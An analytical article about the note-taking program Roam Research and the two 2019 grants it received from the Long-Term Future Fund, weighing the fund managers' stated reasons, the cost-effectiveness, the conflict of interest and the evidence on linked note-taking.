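# Roam Research and its 2019 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

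## What Roam is and why it was built, up to 2019

Roam Research makes Roam, a note-taking program that runs in a web browser. Notes in Roam link to one another, and each note shows which others mention it. Conor White-Sullivan, the chief executive, developed the program with Joshua Brown and opened it to the public in October 2019. That year the company received two charitable grants, $10,000 in August and $20,000 in November, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly tries to reduce the risk of human extinction.

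The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many people in the movement prioritize existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The fund collects donations and makes grants meant to improve the long-term future, mainly by reducing these risks. The LTFF's *August 2019* (2019) report lists 13 recipients, including AI safety researchers, a writer of fiction about existential risk, and a productivity coach. Roam falls loosely into the same category as the coaching. People who work on existential risk spend their days reading, arguing and writing, so a program that made them better at this could in principle help the whole field. Such programs are called tools for thought, a term for software or methods meant to help people think better, alone or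 together.

### From town politics to a note-taking program

White-Sullivan became interested in collective intelligence in "2008 or so", he told Le Cunff in *Interview with Conor White-Sullivan of Roam Research*. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to know and decide things that no member could manage alone. He was studying anthropology at the time, according to Metamuse's podcast interview *Collective intelligence with Conor White-Sullivan* (2023), and his undergraduate thesis was about running a local government somewhat like a wiki, on the theory that residents know things officials don't.

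His first company, Localocracy, put this into practice as an online town common. Residents listed the pros and cons of a local proposal, and the site checked that they were registered voters, in the hope that a crowd of confirmed voters would be hard for a town government to ignore. Localocracy sold the software to newspapers, which were in steep decline. Most of the users were over 60, and White-Sullivan discovered that he didn't much care about road paving or what to name the new library. AOL bought the company anyway. He ended up at the Huffington Post, where, he told Metamuse, he ran a labs group "briefly and poorly" for about a year. (The blurb for 20VC's *How Roam Research Analyse Product Design, Team-Building, The Future of Collaboration Tools* (2020) is kinder: it has him as a co-founder of HuffPost Labs, reporting to Arianna Huffington.)

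He came away from Localocracy mostly with a diagnosis of why it failed. The site needed a critical mass of users in each town, good writing from those users, and a way to pick out the best points from every side without anyone reading all the comments. He was trying to solve all three problems at once and could not isolate any one of them. He also concluded that comments stored as plain strings of text hide the structure of an argument.

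So White-Sullivan narrowed the problem to one person reading twenty authors and mapping where they agree and differ. His model was the *Syntopicon*, an index that Encyclopaedia Britannica published in the 1950s with its set of great Western books. It summarises the main ideas and points to the passages where Kant, Locke or Hegel discuss each one. He wanted a digital version that anyone could make for any subject. A single-user tool needs no critical mass of users, and he could charge for it. It still has to solve a small version of the group problem, because a person's notes from two years ago can be as unfamiliar to them as somebody else's.

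Before writing much software, he tested the idea with friends in the San Francisco Bay Area, using Google Sheets and Workflowy, a program for making nested lists. He asked each friend for the seven best books they had read, then for three big ideas from each book, then for how each idea had affected them and two quotations to support it. He calls this exercise a "learning cult" and used it to find the minimum he would have to build.

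The first people he built for came largely from the existential risk community. He told Le Cunff that the company started by working with people in AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a "Center for Existential Risk" and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that in 2019 also ran the LTFF's legal checks and paid its grants.

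It is unclear exactly when the company began. White-Sullivan gives no year in either interview, and the software directory SourceForge lists 2017 without a source. The best contemporary evidence comes from Alex Zhu, one of the fund managers, who evaluate applications and recommend the fund's grants. Zhu wrote in the August 2019 report that he had talked with White-Sullivan about the app on and off over the previous year. The project therefore existed by about 2018, and a 2017 start is plausible but unconfirmed.

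On 27 October 2019, Lucas (2019), a member of a forum for fans of outlining software, reported in *Roam Research* that Roam had launched publicly within the past couple of weeks.

### How the program works

Everything in Roam is on a page, and every page is a nested list of bullet points called blocks. Each day has its own page, titled with the date. Users tend to type notes there first and decide where they belong later, if at all.

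A user makes a link by putting double square brackets around a phrase, which becomes the title of a page. The link is bidirectional, meaning it also appears on the page it points to.

Suppose a researcher reads a paper by an (invented) epidemiologist, Lena Hart, on 4 November 2019. On that day's page she types one bullet: "Lena Hart finds that closing schools early delayed the peak by two weeks. Do early closures save lives?" She puts double brackets round Hart's name and round the question. The bullet now turns up in three places:

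- on the page for 4 November, where she typed it
- on the page for Lena Hart, in a list of everything that mentions her
- on the page for the question, next to bullets from other papers, some of which she may have forgotten

Roam stores the bullet once and shows it wherever a link leads, so if she corrects "two weeks" to "ten days", the correction appears on all three pages. She can also add a link to a date next month, and the bullet will appear on that day's page. Some users built flash-card systems this way.

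Block references let a user reuse individual bullets. When the researcher drafts a review in December, she types two opening round brackets, finds her bullet about Hart and places it in the draft. The original bullet then shows how many places reuse it, and clicking that number lists them. White-Sullivan told Metamuse that competitors had copied the basic features but missed block references, which he thought were the important part. He wanted people to build statements out of other statements, the way programmers build functions out of functions.

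Roam organizes notes with links instead of folders. A note can belong to as many topics as it has links, whereas a file in a folder has one location, which its owner has to remember. The notes form a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points joined by connections, and the program can draw the whole graph. Within each page, indentation still creates a hierarchy.

Roam's obvious ancestor is the Zettelkasten ("slip box"), a method that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made famous. According to *Roam Is a Note-Taking Tool, and a Dream of a Better Self* (Koss, 2020), Luhmann wrote short notes on index cards, gave each a number, tags and cross-references to other cards, and credited the system with helping him write dozens of books. In Roam, each bullet works like a card, and the program automatically records every cross-reference at both ends.

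Roaman, an account that spoke for the company on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in *Great feedback* that most of the "real great stuff" in a Zettelkasten comes from thinking explicitly about how ideas relate, whatever the tool. Most new users never found the features that support the method, so the company offered everyone an onboarding call, but only a small percentage accepted. These admissions seem important to me because they mean that much of Roam's benefit depended on habits it could encourage but not supply.

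Roam's launch note, in *Roaman's Shortform*, described the program as similar to Workflowy or Google Docs, but with more flexible ways of building structure between ideas. A Workflowy user keeps one big nested list, in which each bullet has a single parent. In Workflowy, the researcher above would have to file Hart's finding under Hart, the question or the date, or else paste it in all three places.

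Gwern, in *Tools for Thought Failure*, saw little new in the 2019 beta, which he thought looked like a personal wiki with more emphasis than usual on backlinks. He is clearly right about links between pages, because Wikipedia has had a "What Links Here" page since the early 2000s. But members of the outlining forum had tried a great many of these programs, and some were struck by Roam's details. Roam also lists places where a page's title appears as ordinary text, so that the user can turn them into links. One member could think of only two other programs that did this, both abandoned. Roam was new in combining these features and in making them all work at the level of the single bullet.

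### What the white paper promised

Roam's white paper was already online when Lucas posted about the launch. Most of it is about things that notes apps don't normally attempt. (A surviving copy lists a different original address from the one Lucas linked, so its wording may come from another revision.)

Roam Research argued that readers of ordinary prose have to work out which claims support which. Roam would let writers show this explicitly. A writer could show that B follows from A, that A follows from C and D together, and that C and D each rest on evidence that anyone can open and check. Writers would also define their terms. Two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound in an empty forest may find that by "sound" one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing.

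Next come the numbers. Users would attach weights to the links between claims, and Roam would use them for Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. The white paper's example is a patient who worries that he carries a disease. In the general population 4% are carriers and 32% belong to an at-risk group, and 80% of carriers belong to that group. The patient belongs to it too. His chance of being a carrier is therefore

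P(carrier | at-risk group) = (0.8 × 0.04) / 0.32 = 0.1

or one in ten, up from one in 25 before the doctor took the group into account. Roam's plan was to do this across a whole graph, so that a change to one weight would automatically update everything that depends on it.

That is much harder than the sum suggests. If five papers support a claim and all five use the same dataset, the program must account for this, or it will count the same evidence five times. Somebody has to record which papers share data, and the white paper gives no procedure for doing so. Two of Roam's selling points are also in tension. Roam praised graphs for capturing feedback loops, as when the symptoms of depression make one another worse, but Bayesian networks, the usual tool for passing probabilities through a graph, do not allow loops.

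The "ultimate goal" was collaborative reasoning. Users would share parts of their graphs, follow people they trust and build on one another's notes without having to agree on a single version, as Wikipedia's editors must. Groups would still need some way to judge which ideas are best. The white paper suggests three options without choosing between them: simple voting, extra weight for people with a good track record, or prediction markets, in which participants bet on outcomes.

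Very little of this existed in 2019. Forum members who tried the program between October and December described backlinks, block references, the graph picture, fast search and links that updated automatically when a page was renamed. None of them mentioned evidence weights or voting. The white paper also describes sharing parts of a graph as something users "will be able to" do, and it has a note marked TODO in place of the diagrams for the decision tools. Several people could edit one database together, but Roam still didn't support sharing notes between databases, which the larger vision depends on, when White-Sullivan spoke to Le Cunff during the pandemic. He expected Roam to remain mainly a "single player tool" for another year or so.

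Roam had not yet delivered on even some of its more modest promises. Another copy of the Roam Research white paper opens by offering users the option to store all their data locally, but forum members complained that they could not work offline at all. White-Sullivan told one of them that a desktop version was three to six months away.

### Sarah Constantin's review

The writer Sarah Constantin (2019) wrote the most thoughtful early account of using Roam, posted on 28 August. She had reviewed the program before, and the LTFF's August report quotes her as calling it potentially as "profound a mental prosthetic as hypertext". Roam used the line as a testimonial.

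Her August piece is calmer and more specific. It begins with the memex, a desk that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945 for storing books and records on microfilm and linking them into trails. Constantin, who used Roam as her memex, stressed that Bush meant the device to be private. She argued that people who do all their thinking in public have to keep it simple enough for strangers, so they never develop long chains of reasoning or concepts of their own.

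She praised the links and the unlimited indentation, but above all how easy Roam was to use. It loaded quickly, and she could add and link pages as fast as she could type, which matters because people stop taking notes when doing so is a chore. She kept pages for concepts and people, and used the daily pages for reading, worries and draft arguments. She indented the supporting points under each claim, making by hand the kind of argument map the white paper described. She found that her thinking became more nuanced and that she noticed when she kept returning to the same ideas.

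Constantin's account is one person's impression, not based on any comparison or measurement, and she disclosed that she knew the founders, though they weren't paying her. She also makes a case for Roam as a private notebook, since nothing she valued required the collaborative features that Roam described as its ultimate goal.

She thought Roam could perhaps replace a documents folder or Google Drive, but she was not quite ready to move her "whole text-based life" into it. In a chat group for programmers, someone who had looked at Roam decided not to trust it with anything important, because the notes were stored on the company's server in a proprietary format. Webster replied in *Anyone seen Roam Research*, passing on a co-founder's assurance that users could already export their data and that more formats were coming. Neville Franks, who was developing a rival program, worried that people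 would spend more time linking and organising their notes than using them.

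## The two grants of 2019 and the reasons given

Roam first applied to the LTFF before opening to the public. Both grants were small, and the few paragraphs the fund published about each are nearly all the public evidence on why a fund for reducing existential risk funded a note-taking program.

### How the fund chose its grants

The fund's managers were unpaid, and most had full-time jobs elsewhere. Anyone could apply while a round was open, usually for about a month, and close to 100 people and organizations applied for the April 2019 round. Oliver Habryka, the manager who answered most of the public's questions, described the review process in comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April post (2019) on the EA Forum, the discussion site where the fund published its grant reports. Each manager read the applications alone and scored them from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet. The managers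 then discussed every application that at least one of them liked on video calls, and followed up with some of the applicants and their references.

Some managers thought this favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good over grants that anyone was excited about, so they changed the method partway through the April round. Each manager named grants worth 15% of the budget, which went through mostly at that manager's discretion. Each also named grants worth 45% of the budget, and the fund added these up until the money ran out. Any manager could veto a grant. The new method barely changed the April list, adding one grant and dropping another.

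In August the managers were still deciding whether to choose grants by vote or by budget, as Habryka wrote in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* (2019). Under the budget method, one manager could have backed Roam almost alone, since 15% of the August round was about $62,000 and Roam got $10,000. The fund's reports don't list the votes, so outsiders can't tell how many managers wanted the grant.

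The published reasons don't settle this either, because the manager most excited about a grant normally wrote them. In April, Habryka told one applicant that his write-ups summarized only his own view, which was a fraction of the fund's total assessment. The August reasons for funding Roam likewise came from a manager who supported the grant.

CEA made the final decision on each grant. It checked that the grant fitted its charitable objectives and was practical to pay, and it sometimes refused. In April the managers recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to prevent burnout and raise productivity among people working on EA and existential risk. CEA turned this down because the proposal did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA refused again, this time because it considered the work outside the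 fund's historical scope. CEA approved the grants to Roam, which also promised to make such people more productive.

### What Roam received

The Long-Term Future Fund made its grants to Roam in the two rounds after April 2019, with payout dates of 31 August and 22 November. People sometimes attribute the money to the April round, but the fund's report *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 recipients, and Roam is not among them. The April round drew the fiercest criticism, much of it aimed at a plan to spend $28,000 on copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction for mathematics olympiad winners. A private donor eventually paid for the books.

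| Round in 2019 | Grant to Roam | Total for the round | Roam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | none | $875,150 (21 grants) | 0% |
| August | $10,000 | $415,697 (13 grants) | 2.4% |
| November | $20,000 | $466,000 (15 grants) | 4.3% |
| All three | $30,000 | $1,756,847 (49 grants) | 1.7% |

The totals in the table match the individual grants on the fund's website, but the EA Forum copy of the August report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) differs. It gives a total of $439,197 and lists the fiction writer Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg at $13,500 instead of $20,000. The grants in that copy add up to only $409,197, exactly $30,000 less than the stated total, so perhaps somebody removed a grant of that size and forgot to change the total.

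The November discrepancy is easier to explain. The website gives the total as $466,000 at the top of the page and $471,000 further down. In the forum copy, Habryka lists the Topos Institute grant at $52,000 instead of $50,000, and a reader pointed out that he had first listed Dixon-Luinenburg's at $23,000 instead of $20,000. Those two differences add up to the $5,000 gap. Roam's figures are the same everywhere, and its share of the year's money rounds to 1.7% even with the higher totals.

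The August grant was probably the smallest the fund could make. In April the fund's minimum grant was $10,000, and Habryka estimated very roughly that each grant cost CEA about another $2,000 in staff time and other overhead.

### Alex Zhu's case in August

Zhu's write-up, in the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, starts with the Zettelkasten, the index-card method that he says Roam automates. He says that people find the system hard to start using, but that those who do start often find it extremely helpful. His one example is a researcher at MIRI who claimed the method had doubled his research productivity.

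This is the most striking claim in the write-up, but it is weak evidence for Roam. It is one unnamed researcher's description of himself, and Zhu relays it without saying how the researcher measured his productivity. The claim is also about the method, which works with paper cards. If a researcher can double his output with cards, Roam's contribution is only what it adds to them, such as faster linking and searching. Roam could also help people who would otherwise never start using the method, though the company itself said that few new users found the relevant features.

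Zhu predicted that if Roam succeeded, an experienced Workflowy user would gain at least as much from switching to Roam as they had from taking up Workflowy. This would be a large gain, because Zhu and many others in EA already saw Workflowy as an integral part of how they thought. He cited Constantin's reviews in support.

He calls the forecast his "inside view", meaning a judgement based on his own understanding of the case rather than on how similar ventures have usually fared. Most of the uncertainty is in the condition "if Roam succeeds", and Zhu gives no probability for that. He also doesn't spell out the link to existential risk, or estimate how much Roam would improve people's work or how many people would benefit.

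When Zhu began talking with White-Sullivan (a friend and former housemate, as he disclosed), he doubted that Roam would ever have active users, let alone achieve its mission. He changed his mind after a call about Roam's application to the fund. Roam's recent progress encouraged him, and he was "sufficiently convinced of the possible upsides of its possible success" to recommend a grant. His wording reflects how speculative the grant was. Zhu doesn't say what that progress was, and he had heard about it from the applicant, though he had a year of earlier conversations to compare it with.

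Zhu switched from Workflowy to Roam himself, and started recommending it to his friends, only after making the grant recommendation. He mentions this along with Roam's "growing base of active users", though he gives no number, and says that the product's progress and the new users had made him significantly more optimistic. His switch is better evidence than the call because it is about the product, and because an experienced Workflowy user had now made the move that his forecast was about. But it cannot have been a reason for the decision, though a reader who skims the write-up could easily take it for one.

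The money was for general operating costs, including expenses for White-Sullivan, one employee and several contractors. The $10,000 would have paid one person for two months at the $60,000 annual salary that Habryka assumed when he worked out CEA's overheads in April. Zhu mentions no milestones and no particular feature that the grant would help build.

### Oliver Habryka's case in November

Applications for the November round closed on 11 October, at about the time of Roam's public launch. The pitch had changed since the August grant. In the one-sentence description of that grant, Roam was "Workflowy, but with much more power to organize your thoughts and collaborate with others." In the November description, it was a note-taking tool "actively used by many EA researchers".

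The managers had less time than usual that autumn because of restructuring and fundraising, so Habryka (2019) kept his reasons short. He reported that since the August grant, many researchers and other employees at organizations working in priority areas had started using Roam and seemed to have benefited a lot. The fund had received many positive testimonials. He also found the product well designed. The forum copy, Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), went up on 5 January, about six weeks after the payout date.

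Use by researchers is a stronger reason than any Zhu had in August, because it concerns the program itself and the users were the people the fund wanted to help. But Habryka doesn't say how many researchers used Roam, where they worked or how they benefited, and "seem to have benefited" is his impression of their experience.

The testimonials are harder to judge, because a lot depends on who collected them. In the same report, Habryka recommended $40,000 for Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a therapist for people working on the future of humanity. He said that the clients' testimonials had come through an independent channel, so the therapist could not have picked out the good ones. He doesn't say this about the testimonials for Roam. People who tried Roam for a week and gave up were also unlikely to write to the fund about it.

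His remark about the design is first-hand but only a single clause long. Unlike Zhu, he does not forecast how valuable Roam would be to its users if it succeeded.

When the fund made its second grant, which was twice the size of the first, Habryka wrote that Roam should try to attract external funding and that the managers did not plan to recommend further grants, mostly because Roam was well suited to raising money from a broader range of funders. In a later comment, he said that he had venture capital in mind. He presented the decision as the managers' "general sense", so it was probably closer to a collective view than the praise that came before it.

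Habryka had described his general approach to grants in the August report. For almost every grant, he could think of projects he would rather fund, but he mostly had to choose from the people who applied. So he often recommended a project that passed "a moderate bar for quality" because it was one of the few available of a kind he thought important. He gave three examples: a community space in Russia, Dixon-Luinenburg's fiction and an informal AI safety conference in Montreal.

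Habryka did not apply this argument to Roam by name, though Roam would fit the pattern if few other makers of tools for thought were applying. Zhu wrote the case for the August grant and gave different reasons, and in November Habryka relied on Roam's users, testimonials and design.

### Did the money buy a stake?

A 2020 press profile of White-Sullivan lists CEA among Roam's investors, along with a freelance journalist and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. CEA paid out the LTFF's grants, so the listing probably refers to the fund's $30,000. Whether CEA really was an investor matters for judging the grants. If the money bought shares or a right to shares, a successful Roam could have paid the fund back and perhaps financed other grants, whereas if it was a gift, any profit belonged to the company's owners.

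Most of the evidence suggests that the payments were gifts. The fund called both of them grants, and neither write-up mentions shares, a loan or repayment. Investors also usually ask for more than Habryka required of his grantees. He explained in the April report that they only had to spend the money on the project they had applied for, subject to any legal restrictions from CEA.

A reader commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund's April post asked why the fund was donating to a forecasting project run by Ozzie Gooen, a software developer, instead of taking equity in it. Habryka replied that owning part of someone else's organization seemed legally confusing or difficult, and that he didn't know whether a US charity could do it. Another commenter liked the idea of setting up legal arrangements for investments, but thought it probably wasn't worth the trouble for one or two companies a year.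 If the fund had bought a stake in Roam, it would have had to solve this problem within months and then not mention it in two public reports.

That isn't impossible, since Habryka was unsure of the law and charities can own shares. CEA could also have invested money from outside the fund. It seems more likely that the profile used "investors" loosely, for anyone who gave Roam money early on. No public source gives the terms of either grant or lists Roam's shareholders, so the question remains unsettled.

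## Should an existential-risk fund pay for note-taking software?

The case for paying for Roam as existential-risk work depends on four claims:

- Roam makes researchers more productive.
- Enough of its users work on existential risk.
- Their extra work lowers the risk.
- Roam would not have got the money from somebody else.

If any one of these claims is badly wrong, the grants did little good. Zhu and Habryka argued for the first two, Zhu with his forecast about Workflowy users and Habryka with his report that Roam was popular among researchers.

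Neither of them argued that more work by these people would lower the risk. This is understandable, since a fund that doubted this would have little reason to pay researchers. But note-taking software helps anyone who uses it, including people whose work has nothing to do with existential risk or adds to it. The write-ups also don't discuss whether Roam could have found the $30,000 elsewhere. Habryka considered other funders only when he explained why the fund would stop funding Roam.

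The fund had paid to improve productivity before. In July 2018, it and a sister fund gave $917,000 to five organizations, partly to encourage them to look for ways to buy back their employees' time. The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 round included $23,000 for Lynette Bye's productivity coaching and $36,982 for Sören Mindermann, a PhD student in AI strategy who wanted to spend less time on things like comparing prices. In those cases the fund knew roughly whose time it would save. It didn't know this with Roam, but software can serve more researchers at almost no extra cost, whereas a coach has limited hours. I think this is the best argument for funding software, although neither manager made it.

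### A break-even example

The fund published no estimate of what Roam had to achieve to be worth the money. The following calculation is only an illustration and uses invented figures for the number of users and the value of their time.

If an hour of a researcher's time is worth $50, the two grants, which totaled $30,000, cost as much as 600 hours of research. If 100 people working on existential risk used Roam, each would have to gain six hours in total for the grants to break even. That is a small gain to expect from a program that people use every day.

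The bar rises quickly under less friendly assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Hours each user must gain |
|---|---|
| 100 users, $50 an hour, all of the benefit due to the grants | 6 |
| Each user first spends three hours learning Roam | 9 |
| Only 20 users work on existential risk | 30 |
| The grants account for a tenth of the benefit | 60 |

The last row matters most. If Roam would probably have survived without the fund, most of the hours it saved would have been saved anyway, and only a fraction of them are due to the grants. Sixty hours is a little over an hour a week for a year, which is still possible but no longer trivial.

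The price of $50 an hour also favors Roam. In August, Zhu recommended $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to do independent AI safety research, and expected the money to last about a year and a half. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 3,000 hours at $10 each. If the fund could have bought more research at that price, Roam would have had to save each of the 100 users 30 hours to be as good a use of the money. Good researchers who can live on so little are presumably rare, so the right price is probably between $10 and $50.

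Zhu cared most about whether people would think better, and counting the hours saved doesn't measure that. One good idea could be worth more than all the time saved, but nobody knows how to estimate its value in advance.

The lack of a published estimate was not unusual. In a discussion of the *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone familiar with the process guessed that managers make explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5–20% of grants. A commenter on *Review of past grants*, which criticizes a different grant, argued that nobody working on the long-term future has analysis comparable to GiveWell's, a charity evaluator known for detailed estimates, and that donors who want such rigour should stick to global health. The commenter seems right about precision, but a rough estimate is still worthwhile because making one at least helps identify the assumptions that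 matter.

### Does linked note-taking improve research?

There appears to be no controlled study of whether Roam improves anyone's thinking or research output. The available evidence consists of testimonials, interviews and one long field study of an add-on for Roam.

The researcher who told Zhu that index cards had doubled his productivity was probably Abram Demski of MIRI, though Zhu doesn't name him. In *The Zettelkasten Method*, published in September 2019, Demski wrote that he had been telling people the gain was "at least 2x" but that it might be closer to three times, especially for producing ideas and developing them in their early stages. White-Sullivan had introduced Demski to the method earlier that year.

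Demski cautioned that other factors had dramatically lowered his overall productivity, so an outsider would not see any boost. He also thought the method might seriously bias which ideas he came up with. He was working on paper, using small index cards held on plastic rings. Each card had an address such as 11a1, so he could insert a new thought between two old ones. He liked some of Roam's features but strongly recommended trying real cards first, because there was something good about them that he didn't fully understand.

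In June 2020 he added that his card collection was growing more slowly. He still found the addresses almost indispensable, but his notes on an idea were mainly useful for minutes, weeks or months. After that they went stale, as his digital notes had, and he preferred to start again. This is awkward for Roam, since White-Sullivan hoped that people would keep building on notes they had written years before.

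The closest evidence on Roam itself comes from *Steps Towards an Infrastructure for Scholarly Synthesis* (Chan, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2024). The team built an add-on that let researchers label notes as questions, claims or evidence and record how these related to one another, then followed its use from August 2021 to March 2024. They observed or dealt directly with 48 researchers, interviewed five users at length and received 41 survey replies. Of the 41 respondents, 23 were using the add-on, nine were still trying it out and nine were not using it. The team estimated from download figures that the add-on had about 30 daily users.

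The people who kept using the program used it heavily. Four users who shared their data had created an average of about 1,400 labelled notes each within a year. Matthew Akamatsu, who runs a cell biology laboratory, said that during a meeting he turned part of a student's project update into an open task, which another student claimed about 30 seconds later. He also used the program to gather each student's recent questions, experiments and results before a meeting, so that he knew enough to be useful.

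But Akamatsu is one of the study's authors, and the lead author, Joel Chan, was already well known as a Roam power user. Much of the evidence on collaboration comes from the authors' own laboratories. The study shows that some researchers can fit this kind of software into serious work and like it. It doesn't show how much they gained, because the team had no comparison group and did not measure whether users wrote more papers or better ones.

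It also bears on the white paper's hope that writers would spell out which claims support which. Chan and colleagues found that users readily labelled claims and evidence but rarely recorded the relations between them, usually just indenting one note under another. A doctoral student who had recorded almost no relations could still find what she needed by following ordinary links. "So I don't care that I did it wrong," she told the researchers. If enthusiasts who had installed a special add-on wouldn't record these relations, Roam's plan to calculate probabilities across a graph of arguments had a serious problem, because the program would have had very little to calculate with.

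Earlier systems of this kind don't supply the missing evidence. Several research communities, including one for Alzheimer's research, adopted software for mapping claims and evidence, but those systems are no longer active and nobody measured their effects. The team cites a separate test in which scientists reported more relevant results when they searched by type of content, such as findings or methods, than when they used an ordinary keyword search. But that test relied on the scientists' own impressions and concerned searching rather than note-taking.

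Research on a rival program has similar limits. *How People Manage Knowledge in their "Second Brains"* (Ferreira, Segura and colleagues, 2025) reports hour-long interviews with seven computer scientists at a Brazilian laboratory about Obsidian, which, like Roam, links notes to one another. The participants showed their own notes as they talked. How they planned to find notes later shaped how they organized them, and several relied on folders, tags or plain search. All seven were current users, so the study left out people who had tried the program and given up. The interviewers also did not measure research output.

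Gwern thinks most people have no use for a Zettelkasten. Entering notes takes time up front, most of them will never be useful, and the few valuable ones help only someone who writes enough to draw on them, perhaps decades later. This objection is weaker for the grants because some people who work on existential risk write for a living, but it suggests that the benefit would be concentrated in a few prolific researchers. Habryka's November write-up also counted "other employees" among Roam's users, and those who write less, such as an office manager, would probably gain less.

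There is also reason to discount enthusiasm about note-taking in general. Matuschak observes in *People who write extensively about note-writing rarely have a serious context* that most people who give advice on note-taking don't seem especially accomplished in any other field, and that their main creative work is writing about productivity. Luhmann, by contrast, was prolific but published only a couple of short essays about his cards. By this standard, Demski's account deserves more weight than most, since he had research problems to apply the method to.

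Even real benefits may not last. Dan Shipper, who runs a newsletter company, used Roam every day and then mostly stopped. In Shipper and O'Hare's *The Fall of Roam*, he says that, judging from Twitter and a casual survey of his friends, other users seemed to have stopped too. A user who leaves after a year could still have gained six hours, but the larger hopes for Roam depended on people continuing to use it.

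The modest break-even figure seems plausible for regular users, but nobody has data on how much the average researcher gained.

### Ozzie Gooen and the seed round

In January 2020 Ozzie Gooen, whose forecasting project had received a grant in April 2019, commented on the Long-Term Future Fund's November report. He noticed that few of the grantees were larger groups receiving repeat grants. Roam was the main one, and the fund planned to stop supporting it. He asked who should pay for small and medium-sized groups doing long-term work.

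Habryka replied that small projects were especially short of money because the big funders concentrated on larger organizations. He thought the LTFF should usually support a project until it had enough of a track record for those funders to evaluate. Roam was different because he had thought it very likely that the company could raise venture capital.

White-Sullivan had emailed Habryka a few days earlier to say that Roam had closed its seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, or rights to shares, to investors. According to Habryka, White-Sullivan partly credited the runway and security that the grant had provided. Habryka concluded that it had been right not to plan further grants.

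That conclusion seems sound, but it concerns future grants and doesn't establish what would have happened without the money already paid. The evidence on that is one email from White-Sullivan, the founder, relayed by the funder he was thanking. Founders have good reasons to be generous in such emails, and he claimed only that the grant was part of the explanation.

The timing makes his account believable. The good news came in January, soon after the second payment. Roam had several people to pay, so $30,000 would not have lasted long, but it could have covered some of the months before investors paid. Without it, Roam might have run out of money, or it might have borrowed from a friend or raised the same round a little later or on worse terms. If Roam would have run out of money, the grants deserve a lot of credit for everything that followed. Otherwise, they deserve little or none.

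If Habryka was right that investors were very likely to back Roam, the company probably had a decent chance without the fund, which makes the weaker outcomes more likely. Investors later valued Roam at $200 million, which also suggests it could have done without the grants, though nobody knew about that valuation in 2019.

A related problem is that the makers of useful software can charge for it. In a discussion under the August report, Habryka said that getting people to pay was a basic check on whether a project was doing anything real, and that he had encouraged Bye to charge for her coaching. A researcher who gains six hours from Roam and values their time at $50 an hour should be willing to pay up to $300 for it. A grant then makes sense mainly before the product is ready to sell, or if the researcher's work matters far more to the world than to the researcher. Both could have been true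 of Roam in August 2019.

Gooen was glad about the seed round but uneasy about venture capital for tools that people in EA use. Investors need a company to grow very large, and he worried that the sacrifices this requires could make a tool much less useful to EA. He had felt this pressure while working on Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for calculating with uncertain numbers. He conceded that Roam might be one of the lucky exceptions, but he didn't recommend that others copy its approach.

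I find this worry more interesting than whether Roam needed the money. The features in the white paper that would have helped most with hard arguments, such as weighted evidence, would appeal to few people, while a company with investors to satisfy has a strong incentive to build for people who want a pleasant place to keep their notes. The fund told Roam to look for outside funding, which saved the fund's money for other projects but also encouraged the company to take the course Gooen distrusted.

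The exchange was friendly, and Gooen said his main point wasn't really about Roam. It still seems to be the closest thing to a public dispute over these grants on the EA Forum or LessWrong. People on LessWrong questioned the product, asking for example who owned the data and what would happen to it if the company disappeared, but they weren't discussing the grants. In 2021 an EA Forum commenter suggested that Roam might count as "extremely more successful than expected", but said they hadn't thought about it much.

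### Zhu's friendship with White-Sullivan

Three of the four write-ups Zhu contributed to the August report disclose a potential conflict of interest. White-Sullivan was a friend and former housemate, Stag Lynn was living with Zhu when the fund made the grant, and the third grantee had been a friend since their undergraduate years.

A commenter on the August report asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest in general. Habryka answered that the manager with the conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, would describe it in the managers' voting spreadsheet. The others then decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote, and so far they had always agreed with the manager's own view. Because of the managers' veto, Habryka was confident that the fund would not approve a grant if one of them saw a strong conflict and no independent evidence supported the grant.

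The managers had no precise definition of a conflict of interest at the time. CEA was drafting a stricter policy, mainly about grants to the managers' own organizations or closely related ones. The commenter found the explanation reassuring and wished it had been in the report.

Habryka also said that the fund described a conflict in its write-up when the conflicted manager's vote had mattered to the decision. If the fund followed that practice here, Zhu's vote probably mattered to Roam's first grant. Habryka added his own assessment of Lynn as a check on Zhu's, but the August report contains no second opinion on Roam. His favourable write-up of Roam in November partly makes up for this, because he had looked at the product himself and mentioned no personal tie. By then, however, the fund had already paid out the first $10,000.

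I don't see much reason to suspect favouritism. Zhu began as a sceptic, and the friendship gave him more information than a written application would have. But liking someone can also make their progress look more impressive, and the August case depended heavily on Zhu's impression of Roam's progress. An assessment from a manager who didn't know White-Sullivan would have been easy to add.

### Later funding for similar tools

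Funders interested in existential risk later spent far more on software for researchers, but the largest known sums went to AI assistants. Longterm Wiki's *Unrestricted donation* lists a $50,000 grant from the LTFF in April 2019 to Ought, the organization that later built Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. It also lists $5 million from May 2022 for work on Elicit, about 167 times what Roam received, and another $358,000 from January 2023.

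A venture capital firm in the field study made a similar move. It had used the add-on for Roam to map scientific opportunities and the obstacles to them. The firm left Roam, partly because it lacked version control, comments and detailed permissions, and began experimenting with an assistant based on a language model. The employee who had led the project told Chan and colleagues that the lasting effect was "more of a cultural change than a procedural change".

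It is unclear whether the LTFF or similar funders paid for any note-taking software in 2025 or 2026. In a later appeal for donations, the fund's supporters emphasized early-stage AI safety researchers, people moving into existential-risk work, and funding independent of AI companies. They also mentioned potentially high-impact "weirder" projects, which could include another Roam, but not tools for thought.

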